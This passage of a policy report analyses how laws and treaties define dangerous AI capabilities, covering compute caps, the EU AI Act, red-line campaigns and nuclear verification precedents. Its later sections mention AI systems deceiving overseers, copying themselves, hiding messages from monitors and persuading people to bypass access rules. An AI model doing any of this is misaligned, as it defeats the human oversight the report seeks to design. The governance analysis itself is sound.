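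*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to think progress might slow under a cap. It attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that helped more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If developers couldn't train larger models, they might get less from such changes, and multiplying by three each year would overstate the danger. Part of this evidence is extrapolated, though, so relying on the slowdown would be risky.

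Even an accurate average could hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. A treaty body could lower the limit every year to keep up with a steady decline, but it might have no warning of another change like that.

### What the count leaves out

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but it does better on a range of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines models' scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 on this scale, and GPT-5 gets 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. By the paper's formula for converting these scores into time horizons, GPT-5's should be about eight times as long as GPT-4.5's.

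Some of that difference may come from inference, the computing a model does when it is used. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model made up the difference with inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if such a trade were possible, a model at MIRI's limit could match one trained with a hundred times as much compute. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's performance can change without further training.

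Barnett replies that a model that needed a lot of inference to become dangerous might also need a large cluster, which the agreement would already require to be monitored. But the inspectors would mainly be checking for prohibited training. The draft allows people to run existing models, and telling dangerous inference from harmless inference is harder than checking for prohibited training.

Post-training can also add capability with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23 FLOP, which is MIRI's limit on further training. The draft would therefore allow typical fine-tuning of any existing model up to that size, although inspectors would have to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP. For a model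 trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% would be ten times the limit.

Developers could also build on existing models. *Beyond Training* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe how a developer might stay under a threshold by reusing parts of old models or expanding a small one. In distillation, a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one, so it benefits from training compute that doesn't appear in its own total. The draft counts computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The compute used to produce the stronger model's answers seems to fall outside this definition. The agreement would let people keep the models they had, so there would be many strong ones to learn from.

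Even the operations that clearly count can be counted in different ways. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes less work than one on 16-bit numbers, so a developer might count two 8-bit operations as one. Scher and colleagues prevent this by using either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Their definitions don't specify whether the compute from successive training runs on the same model is added together. Ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be under the limit, but together they would use nine times the limit. Lawyers could fix this in an annex, but an annex on algorithmic progress would be much harder to write, because that progress could change what the limit means by a factor of thousands in two years.

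*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. MIRI cites her and a paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler when it admits that compute tracks capability only roughly, but it concludes that a government that doesn't know how much compute is dangerous should set a low limit. This is persuasive if one already believes that a dangerous level exists and may be close. Someone who thinks that level is far away will see a low limit as a ban on many useful models.

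### Choosing the number

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals for an international agreement that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. MIRI's proposal sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another sets it at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest limits equals more than six years of algorithmic progress. The limits may differ partly because the drafters have different goals, but choosing a limit also requires some belief about which capabilities appear at which scale.

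MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Developers can use scaling laws to predict how training compute affects a model's error in predicting text. But a treaty drafter would have to work out how that error relates to benchmark scores, and how those scores relate to real dangers. Both steps depend on evaluations. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have changed.

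So MIRI relies on experience with existing models instead. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and MIRI didn't consider even the leading models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, so it set the limit below the compute used to train those leading models. This takes less guesswork than predicting where danger begins, because people have already used and tested the models. But the limit still depends on a judgement about capabilities, and MIRI researchers have argued that tests are poor at ruling out capabilities.

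The judgement has also become harder since MIRI made it, because OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and Anthropic has declared its AI research threshold met. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control inference as well as training. Countries that wanted to adopt the draft now would first have to decide whether any existing model had reached that point, which would require a capability threshold and evidence from evaluations.

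The draft also relies on evaluations after it takes effect. The technical body can require tests of the models that developers train within the limits, and it uses the results to decide whether to change those limits. This is a milder form of the dependency in knowledge. After a surprising test result, the body would lower the limit for future runs, and nobody would have to argue about whether the tested model had been legal. But this correction helps only if the first surprising model doesn't cause a catastrophe, so MIRI wants the limits to start well below the level that worries it.

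### Compute as a filter

Koessler and colleagues prefer a two-stage approach that uses compute only to select which models must be evaluated, then uses the results to determine which rules apply to them.

Mistakes do much less harm under this approach. If a harmless model is over the line, its developer has to pay for some tests, whereas under MIRI's ban nobody could build the model. Regulators can therefore set the line cautiously without knowing exactly where danger begins. They can also keep the line useful without controlling research, provided they lower it as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a line at 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^23 in a little over four years to catch models of the same ability. By then, many more developers could afford to train a model above it.

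A compute filter can still miss the more capable models. If the estimates of their training compute are right, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, so a threshold set between them would have required an evaluation of GPT-4.5 but not of the more capable GPT-5. Regulators could add other triggers, such as a high score on a cheap benchmark, but some of those would work only after training.

MIRI's main objection is that the evaluation may come too late. This problem, which applies to any test of a finished model, matters much less for a rule about release than for a red line against creating certain models.

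MIRI's draft contains something like a filter. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, compute determines only which runs get inspectors, who can look for alarming capabilities during training. A defender of the two-stage approach could propose replacing the ban on larger runs with this system, testing every large run regularly and ordering it to stop if the results were bad. That would work if dangerous capabilities developed slowly enough for the tests to detect them in time. MIRI doubts that anyone can count on this, because no one can yet confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

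## Lists of forbidden capabilities in laws and treaties

The EU AI Act already uses training compute as a filter, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend, with a capability threshold behind it. Legislators had to write that threshold into the law to define which general-purpose models count as models "with systemic risk". The Act doesn't ban these models, but it gives their providers extra duties to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and protect the models from theft.

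### The moving threshold in the EU AI Act

Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't list any dangerous abilities. *Recital 111*, which explains the reasons for the rule, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

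The threshold therefore depends on what other models can do. If c is a model's capability and F(t) is the level of the most advanced models on date t, the model is over the threshold when

c ≥ F(t)

F(t) rises whenever someone releases a better model. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the leading models in November 2025, but less than five months later Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of it. A new model exactly as good as Opus 4.5 could have counted as high-impact at the start of that period but not at the end.

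With a moving threshold, legislators don't need to know at what level models become dangerous. The threshold also still works when a benchmark saturates, because any harder test that ranks the models can replace the old one. Rankings can also remain valid despite some errors that make absolute scores unusable, as they did when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath.

A relative threshold doesn't track danger, because a model that can help a novice grow a pathogen can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. The Act also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced", which could mean the top three or everything released in the past year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the level will change over time, but they don't specify a benchmark or how far behind the leading model a model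 can be and still qualify.

### A presumption that providers can rebut

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has no numerical threshold, but the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. Providers must estimate their compute before a large training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. They can therefore give notice before the model exists, when its capabilities cannot yet be tested.

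A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model doesn't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, but it can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

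This reverses the burden of proof, and compute determines when the reversal begins. A provider that wants an exemption must prove that its model is less capable than the leading models. For that it needs their scores under comparable test conditions, and ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra show how much those conditions can matter. The provider also has a reason not to test thoroughly, since every ability it fails to find helps its case. The Commission strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected tools, which gives officials some basis for questioning suspiciously low scores.

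The definition moves with the leading models, but the compute threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. As the largest training runs grow, models just above the threshold fall further behind the leaders, so the presumption covers more models that don't fit the definition. An efficient developer may also match the leaders with less compute, and the Commission can designate such a model individually. It has to consider the criteria in an annex. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces them, and the first are the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. *Recital 111* also mentions the model's autonomy, its tools and the number of people who use it. Because the number of users isn't a capability, the Commission could designate a mediocre model for its reach.

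The Commission also has to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. On 27 July 2026, the text still had the original figure and named no benchmark. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks, which amounts to a legal demand for construct validity. That demand would be hard to meet with compute alone, since GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5.

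The guidelines show how a law can use an indicator without replacing the definition. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission checks whether it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets both criteria, but the Commission says it isn't general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Officials can overrule the indicator because the Act also defines in words what the indicator is meant to identify.

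### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice lists the dangers missing from Article 51. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

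For each of these, the provider must divide the risk into measurable tiers defined in terms of capabilities. The definitions may also include other criteria, such as risk estimates or a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

That last condition forces companies to describe the next level of danger before they have a model that poses it. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to write another. The new tier will still depend on what the company learned from testing the last model. But the company has to commit to it before the next results come in, which makes it harder to move a threshold that a model has just crossed.

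Signatories also have to allow a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, including poor elicitation. In a hypothetical case, a company's tier begins where a model succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks. If past models have usually gained about ten percentage points once outsiders found better ways to prompt them, the company might treat a score of 40% as reaching the tier. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

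The Code also does not specify which measurement to use, so two companies could put the same model in different tiers. It improves on the verbal thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised, but leaves companies to do most of the work of defining capabilities.

Officials only recently gained the power to challenge that work. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about security and external evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

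### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

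The definition covered two cases that many company policies leave vague. It included models that someone could easily modify to have these abilities, and it still applied if the developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous abilities.

But the order didn't specify how to determine whether a model met the definition. It told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report to the government. Until then, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower figure for biology reflected a judgement about danger and didn't depend on any test result.

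The department never replaced the interim figures. In September 2024, it proposed detailed reporting rules that still relied on compute, but it hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. For almost fifteen months, the American government had a list of dangerous capabilities but no agreed test for any of them, so the reporting requirements depended on compute alone.

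The threshold of 10^26 operations was a crude proxy for dangerous capabilities, but it may have been tolerable because the order required only reports. A developer whose harmless model exceeded the threshold only had to file them. If the order had banned dual-use models, developers would have disputed the definition's wording.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners for a treaty want prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but its text doesn't specify any. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

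The organisers left out specific lines on purpose. One of them explained soon after the launch that the exact wording had to come from negotiations, and that including a specific line would probably have ended the project. Even the core team disagreed about the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good.

A critic replied that, without specific lines, the call amounted to asking for good AI regulation. People could sign it while imagining different prohibitions, and would then disagree once somebody wrote them down. The organiser answered that any threshold has to be somewhat arbitrary. Aviation regulators could have set their acceptable accident rate ten times higher or lower, but what matters is that they chose a number and enforce it.

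The comparison with aviation is only half convincing. An arbitrary number is fine when everybody knows what is being counted, as with plane crashes. With AI, people often disagree about what to count, as with the researchers' week of work in the hypothetical ban.

The call's website gives examples, without endorsing them, that show how hard the drafting will be. One would prohibit AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, this might cover any model that can explain undergraduate chemistry. Another would apply to finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can consistently repair them. That threshold depends on the defenders' speed, so a legal model could become illegal if software companies cut their security staff.

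After the launch, the French Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that run the campaign, set out a research agenda to fill the gaps. The agenda includes drafting legal wording that countries could adopt, finding ways to verify compliance without exposing companies' secrets, and building a public tracker of how close models are to each line. It also includes finding out which red lines would be harmful. For instance, OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2 in 2019, but in retrospect a ban on models as good as its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

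The agenda suggests merging the companies' own thresholds into a minimum that all of them already support. For AI research, it starts with OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold acceleration and an earlier Anthropic threshold of about double the usual pace. The two companies agree that a line has been crossed only at the higher level, so a minimum built this way would be as lax as the laxest threshold in the industry. Negotiators could choose the stricter number instead, but then they couldn't claim that everyone had already accepted it.

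### What has followed

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss possible red lines. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary by The Future Society, the campaign's other main organiser, records proposals on subjects ranging from nuclear launches to children's safety. For AI systems that improve themselves, participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a slowdown or a halt, but left them "yet to be defined". They noted that AI already helps to build AI and that the process is continuous, so any particular limit will look arbitrary.

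Many of them also feared that red lines would remain symbolic without technical means of verification. They thought gradually aligning existing laws, procurement rules and standards was more promising than waiting for a major treaty. The summary suggests using reports of real accidents and near misses to decide where new lines are needed. This would add evidence from sources other than lists and tests, although lines drawn this way would come too late to prevent the first accident.

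By the end of July 2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had reported workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. The same few dangers kept coming up, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The campaign's progress report doesn't mention any agreement between governments on the wording of a new red line.

The United States and China began more formal talks on AI after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that September. The American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Officials can use an incident channel to report anything alarming without first agreeing on what counts as a dangerous capability, but a joint prohibition would need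 a shared definition.

### Why a ban on an outcome comes too late

Some people who want to ban artificial general intelligence define it by its possible result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, argues that this definition can't work as law because nobody could prove a breach until extinction had occurred, and then no court would be left to hear the case.

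The lawyer proposes banning precursors, the specific abilities that would make such a catastrophe possible. The essay's examples of what an AI law might name are self-replication, gathering resources on a large scale and systematic deception. Other laws already work like this. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security before anyone has stolen the data, and American export law punishes supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

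It also calls for precise thresholds, because companies are good at exploiting vague ones. Multinationals, for example, legally avoid most of the tax that a smaller firm would pay. The lawyer argues that a society can survive if attempts to evade its tax rules are 80% successful, but might not survive the same level of evasion of a ban on AI that could kill everyone. If experts don't define the capabilities, policymakers will use whatever is easiest to measure, which is probably compute.

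The objection is decisive against a ban that applies only after the outcome has occurred. It is weaker against the words "could lead to", which describe a risk threshold. A rule about risk can apply in advance, but it requires an estimate of the risk, which nobody can yet make reliably. MIRI's draft agreement describes superintelligence in terms of the outcome but avoids the problem by prohibiting large training runs.

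Naming precursors brings back the problems of capability thresholds. "Systematic deception", for example, needs an indicator and a cut-off. Under strict liability, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove a company's intent but still has to show what the model can do. A list of precursors also works only if catastrophe depends on the listed abilities. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, and physicists knew this before diplomats wrote treaties on nuclear weapons. There is no comparable proof that an AI system must be able to copy itself before it can become dangerous.

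### What the nuclear figures limit

The essay's main evidence is that nuclear agreements succeeded by banning precursors above exact limits. The official documents give a different picture:

| Figure in the essay | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-yield tests | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but contains no number and doesn't define an explosion. It has not entered into force |
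| 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | Safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Helps inspectors to plan their work. Countries may own more |
| A 500 kg payload carried 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Member governments have a strong presumption against exporting such missiles. They may build their own, and the regime isn't a treaty |

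The IAEA's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, so the material itself can weigh more. Inspectors use these quantities to decide how closely to watch a site and how quickly they would need to notice a theft.

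Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, over a thousand times the 8 kg defined as a "significant quantity". This is legal because Japan has declared the material and inspectors monitor it. A country that secretly diverted less than 8 kg to a weapons programme would still be breaking its obligations.

So the figure works much like a precautionary designation. It marks the point at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, and reaching it leads to closer attention. That makes it a good precedent for using compute or a cheap benchmark to select models for evaluation, but a poor one for banning models that score above a certain level.

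The missile regime's careful statement of test conditions is more useful. Its technical annex calculates a rocket's range with full tanks, on the trajectory that takes it furthest, in a standard atmosphere without wind. Operating restrictions don't count, so a manufacturer can't get a missile below the 300 km threshold by telling customers to fly it only 250 km. Similarly, an AI developer shouldn't be able to get a model below a capability threshold by putting a filter in front of it.

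The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for an actual ban on a capability. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which it had been tested, which is an operational definition. It defined the range of a cruise missile as the distance the missile could cover before its fuel ran out, whether or not it had ever flown that far.

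The definition for cruise missiles led to a dispute. The United States accused Russia of developing a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a forbidden range, while Russia put the missile's maximum range at 480 km. The two governments had agreed on a number and a definition, but this didn't give them a way to agree on the evidence. They never settled the matter, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

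### Measuring 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, came even closer to the AI problem, because the instrument itself was in doubt. American scientists couldn't visit Soviet test sites, so they estimated the size of each explosion from distant earthquake detectors. Seismologists relate the magnitude m of the shock to the yield Y with a formula of the form

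m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The value of *a* depends on the rock. The Americans had calibrated their formula mainly on tests in Nevada, where the ground absorbs a good deal of the shock. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is on older, colder rock that transmits the shock better, so the same bomb produced a larger signal there.

If b is 0.75 and a is 0.3 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, which is about the difference seismologists found, then using the Nevada formula for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would appear to be an illegal test of 250 kilotons.

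In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the pattern of Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

The treaty had included a remedy from the start. The two sides would exchange the yields and locations of some past tests so that each could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, and the United States was reluctant to ratify because it doubted that its measurements were accurate enough to verify compliance.

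The two governments solved this circular problem by adding a second way to measure yield. In 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could calculate the yield from the speed at which the cable shortened, without knowing how the rock would carry the signal across a continent. New rules on verification followed, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

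Neither side had to change the limit or redefine a kiloton, because both accepted that an explosion's yield doesn't depend on what the detectors show. A treaty that described a forbidden capability separately from its test would have the same advantage. But evaluators have nothing as good as the cable for checking a benchmark, and they are unlikely to have sixteen years to develop it.

Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. AI developers can't predict their models' capabilities exactly either, so an AI treaty might need a similar allowance. That would be safe only if the limit were well below the level at which a single breach would be a disaster.

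### Forbidding behaviour

Drafters could avoid some of these measurements by prohibiting what AI systems do instead of what they can do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides its examples into "uses" and "behaviors", but it explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a description of capabilities. Several of the examples would indeed ban systems "capable of" something. The difference matters a good deal for enforcement, as three versions of a rule about self-copying show:

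| Rule | How an inspector could check it | When a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: no model may be able to copy itself to other computers | Test the model in a sealed network | Once the model exists |
| Behaviour: no model may copy itself without permission | Read the logs or find the copy | When it tries |
| Access: nobody may give a model control of the computers it runs on | Inspect the model's permissions | When someone grants access |

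A rule about behaviour doesn't require testers to find a model's best performance. If a model has copied itself to another company's server, nobody needs to ask whether it had the right tools or enough attempts. Everyday use also provides far more evidence than testing. If a model does something forbidden in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but at ten million conversations a day it will happen about ten times daily.

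A drawback is that the act has to occur before the rule is broken. This is tolerable if the first act does limited damage or if the rule also covers failed attempts. Under a rule that covers attempts, a model that tries to copy itself and is stopped by a firewall has broken the rule without escaping. Such rules don't help against a model whose first attempt succeeds and can't be undone, or against one that makes no attempt until nobody can stop it.

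Inspectors also have to be able to observe the forbidden behaviour. A company can log what happens on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without keeping records. Participants at the London meeting wanted to forbid AI systems from coordinating through messages hidden in ordinary text. The Future Society notes that such messages are nearly impossible to detect with normal monitoring. A rule that a human must approve each military strike is also hard to check, because the human may be approving everything the machine recommends.

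Rules about access and use avoid more of the problem because they apply to people, who make the relevant decision before the model acts. The London participants suggested denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services. An inspector can check permissions without knowing how capable the model is. But the participants also recognized that a capable model might get around the restriction or persuade a person to act for it, so the reliability of an access rule still depends on the model's capabilities.

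Governments have found it easiest to agree on prohibitions. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. All of UNESCO's member states have adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The EU AI Act prohibits practices such as manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, while its capability threshold leads only to extra duties. None of these prohibitions requires measuring the upper limit of a model's ability.

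Scientists who have tried to write red lines for the most advanced AI systems have needed rules about both behaviour and capability. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing at which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others called for such limits. The resulting statement includes a rule about behaviour, that no AI system should take actions to unduly increase its own power, and a rule about capability, that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* makes developers responsible for demonstrating that their systems won't cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof.

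One of the statement's lines is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines or how likely it is to do so. Without this line, a developer's evidence about the others would be unreliable. But this line is also a capability threshold, and it is hard to test for because a model that had crossed it would be unusually good at passing the test.

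## Who decides, and how a definition is revised

The scientists who met in Beijing wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems won't cross a red line. That still requires someone to judge the demonstration and someone to revise the red line if it proves wrong. Several proposals leave lists of capabilities and tests dependent on each other but try to prevent that dependence from causing harm.

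### Working back from acceptable harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk. To do this, a company or regulator maps the steps that lead from a model to a particular harm, then works out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk above that level.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government fears that criminals will use a model to black out a regional power grid. It decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of such a blackout by more than one percentage point. For small risks, the increase is roughly

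n × (s − s₀) × b

Here n is the number of serious attempts a year, s is the chance that an attempt gets into the grid's control network with the model's help, s₀ is the chance without it, and b is the chance that criminals who get in cause a blackout.

| Input | Invented value | Who could supply a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable increase in risk | 1 percentage point | Elected politicians |
| n | 5 | Police and intelligence agencies |
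| b | 2% | Grid engineers |
| s₀ | 2% | Investigators of past attacks, or testers with a control group |

Solving 5 × (s − 0.02) × 0.02 = 0.01 gives s = 0.12, so a model is over the threshold if it gets criminals into the network more than 12% of the time. The government could choose this figure before any model came near it, so no developer could complain that the drafters had picked it to catch a particular product.

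Applying the threshold still requires evaluations. The 12% refers to real criminals attacking a real grid, but testers will measure success on a practice network, so they need a study of how the two success rates are related. The map of steps also depends on earlier tests. The government assumed that the model helps criminals only to get in. If a test showed that it also helped them switch off the power once inside, raising b from 2% to 10% for criminals who use it, the threshold would fall from 12% to 2.4%.

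The other inputs matter just as much. With 25 attempts a year instead of 5, the threshold would be 4%. If only 0.2% of break-ins led to a blackout, the formula would give 102%, so no model could cross the threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know about attackers and weak points in society, so neither can fill in such a table alone.

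Someone also has to choose the acceptable risk, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. If the government in the example allowed an increase of only a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold would be 3%. Testers would need around 3,800 attempts with the model and as many without it to reliably distinguish that from the 2% that criminals manage without a model.

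The limit also depends on how many dangers share it. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A treaty that listed ten dangerous capabilities and allowed one percentage point for each would allow about ten percentage points in total.

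A developer who wanted a high threshold could argue for low estimates at every step. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the result. Because the estimates are so unreliable, they would use the calculation to inform a capability threshold but not to determine it. That seems right, since the 12% could easily be wrong. The calculation is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who would set the threshold at 4% and 12% can find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals, which the police might be able to answer, or about how many blackouts are acceptable, which has to be decided politically.

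### Getting evaluators to agree

People still have to apply a derived threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

Before adopting a clause, drafters could give it to three teams, along with the same older model, and see whether they reach the same result. The power-grid clause would probably fail this test at first. One team might let the model try ten times and another only once, or one might recruit professional hackers and another students. The drafters could then specify those conditions in the clause before anyone's product depended on the result.

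They would have to choose the models for this exercise carefully. If two teams each put 90% of models below the threshold at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without having learned anything about the models. Agreement on a model that can barely write a program is also uninformative. The informative cases are models close to the threshold, such as the July 2026 models that Anthropic put below its AI research threshold but METR thought might be over it.

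A usable threshold requires agreement but, as with Regnault's thermometers, agreement doesn't prove that the result is right. Two teams that rely on a benchmark with a bad answer key will reach the same wrong verdict.

Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety, because both the risk estimates and the tests may be wrong. For models that a developer plans to release for anyone to download, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They advise developers to consider the whole range of uncertainty in a result. Suppose the threshold is 12% and a model gets into the practice network 9% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 13%. Because the interval includes the threshold, they would have the testers collect more data before clearing the model. Two evaluators who disagree about the average may still agree that the model can't be cleared yet.

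### Correcting the definition and the test in turn

Hasok Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for the way people improved the thermometer. They started with a standard they knew was imperfect, used it to build a better one, and then used the better one to correct the first.

The first standard of temperature was touch, but lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold. Thermoscopes, early instruments without numbers, showed only which of two things was hotter. People first trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch, and later trusted them over touch when the two disagreed. Thermoscopes also helped people look for things that were always equally hot, such as boiling water, which they could use as fixed points for a numbered scale. In the 1850s, James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used ordinary thermometers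 to estimate how far air thermometers strayed from a scale that Thomson had derived from the theory of heat. Scientists could then correct the readings of the same kind of instrument they had relied on. Nobody knew the true temperature in advance at any stage, but people at each stage could find errors they couldn't have detected before.

Drafters of capability thresholds could work the same way, starting with a rough definition and a rough test. Whether they would improve them as steadily depends on conditions that scientists studying heat could take for granted.

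Iteration works only if its mistakes are survivable. A bad thermometer might have set Regnault back a few months. Errors about AI models have also been correctable so far, as supporters of iteration can point out. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra before the company realised that the model might be Critical, and it could still tighten its controls afterwards. But that record comes from models whose worst mistakes people could contain, and each new threshold describes something more dangerous than the last. Setting a threshold well below the feared level adds a margin of safety, because people can then make their mistakes where they do less harm. This works if abilities grow gradually. If a model can jump over the whole margin in one generation, the first error may happen at the feared level.

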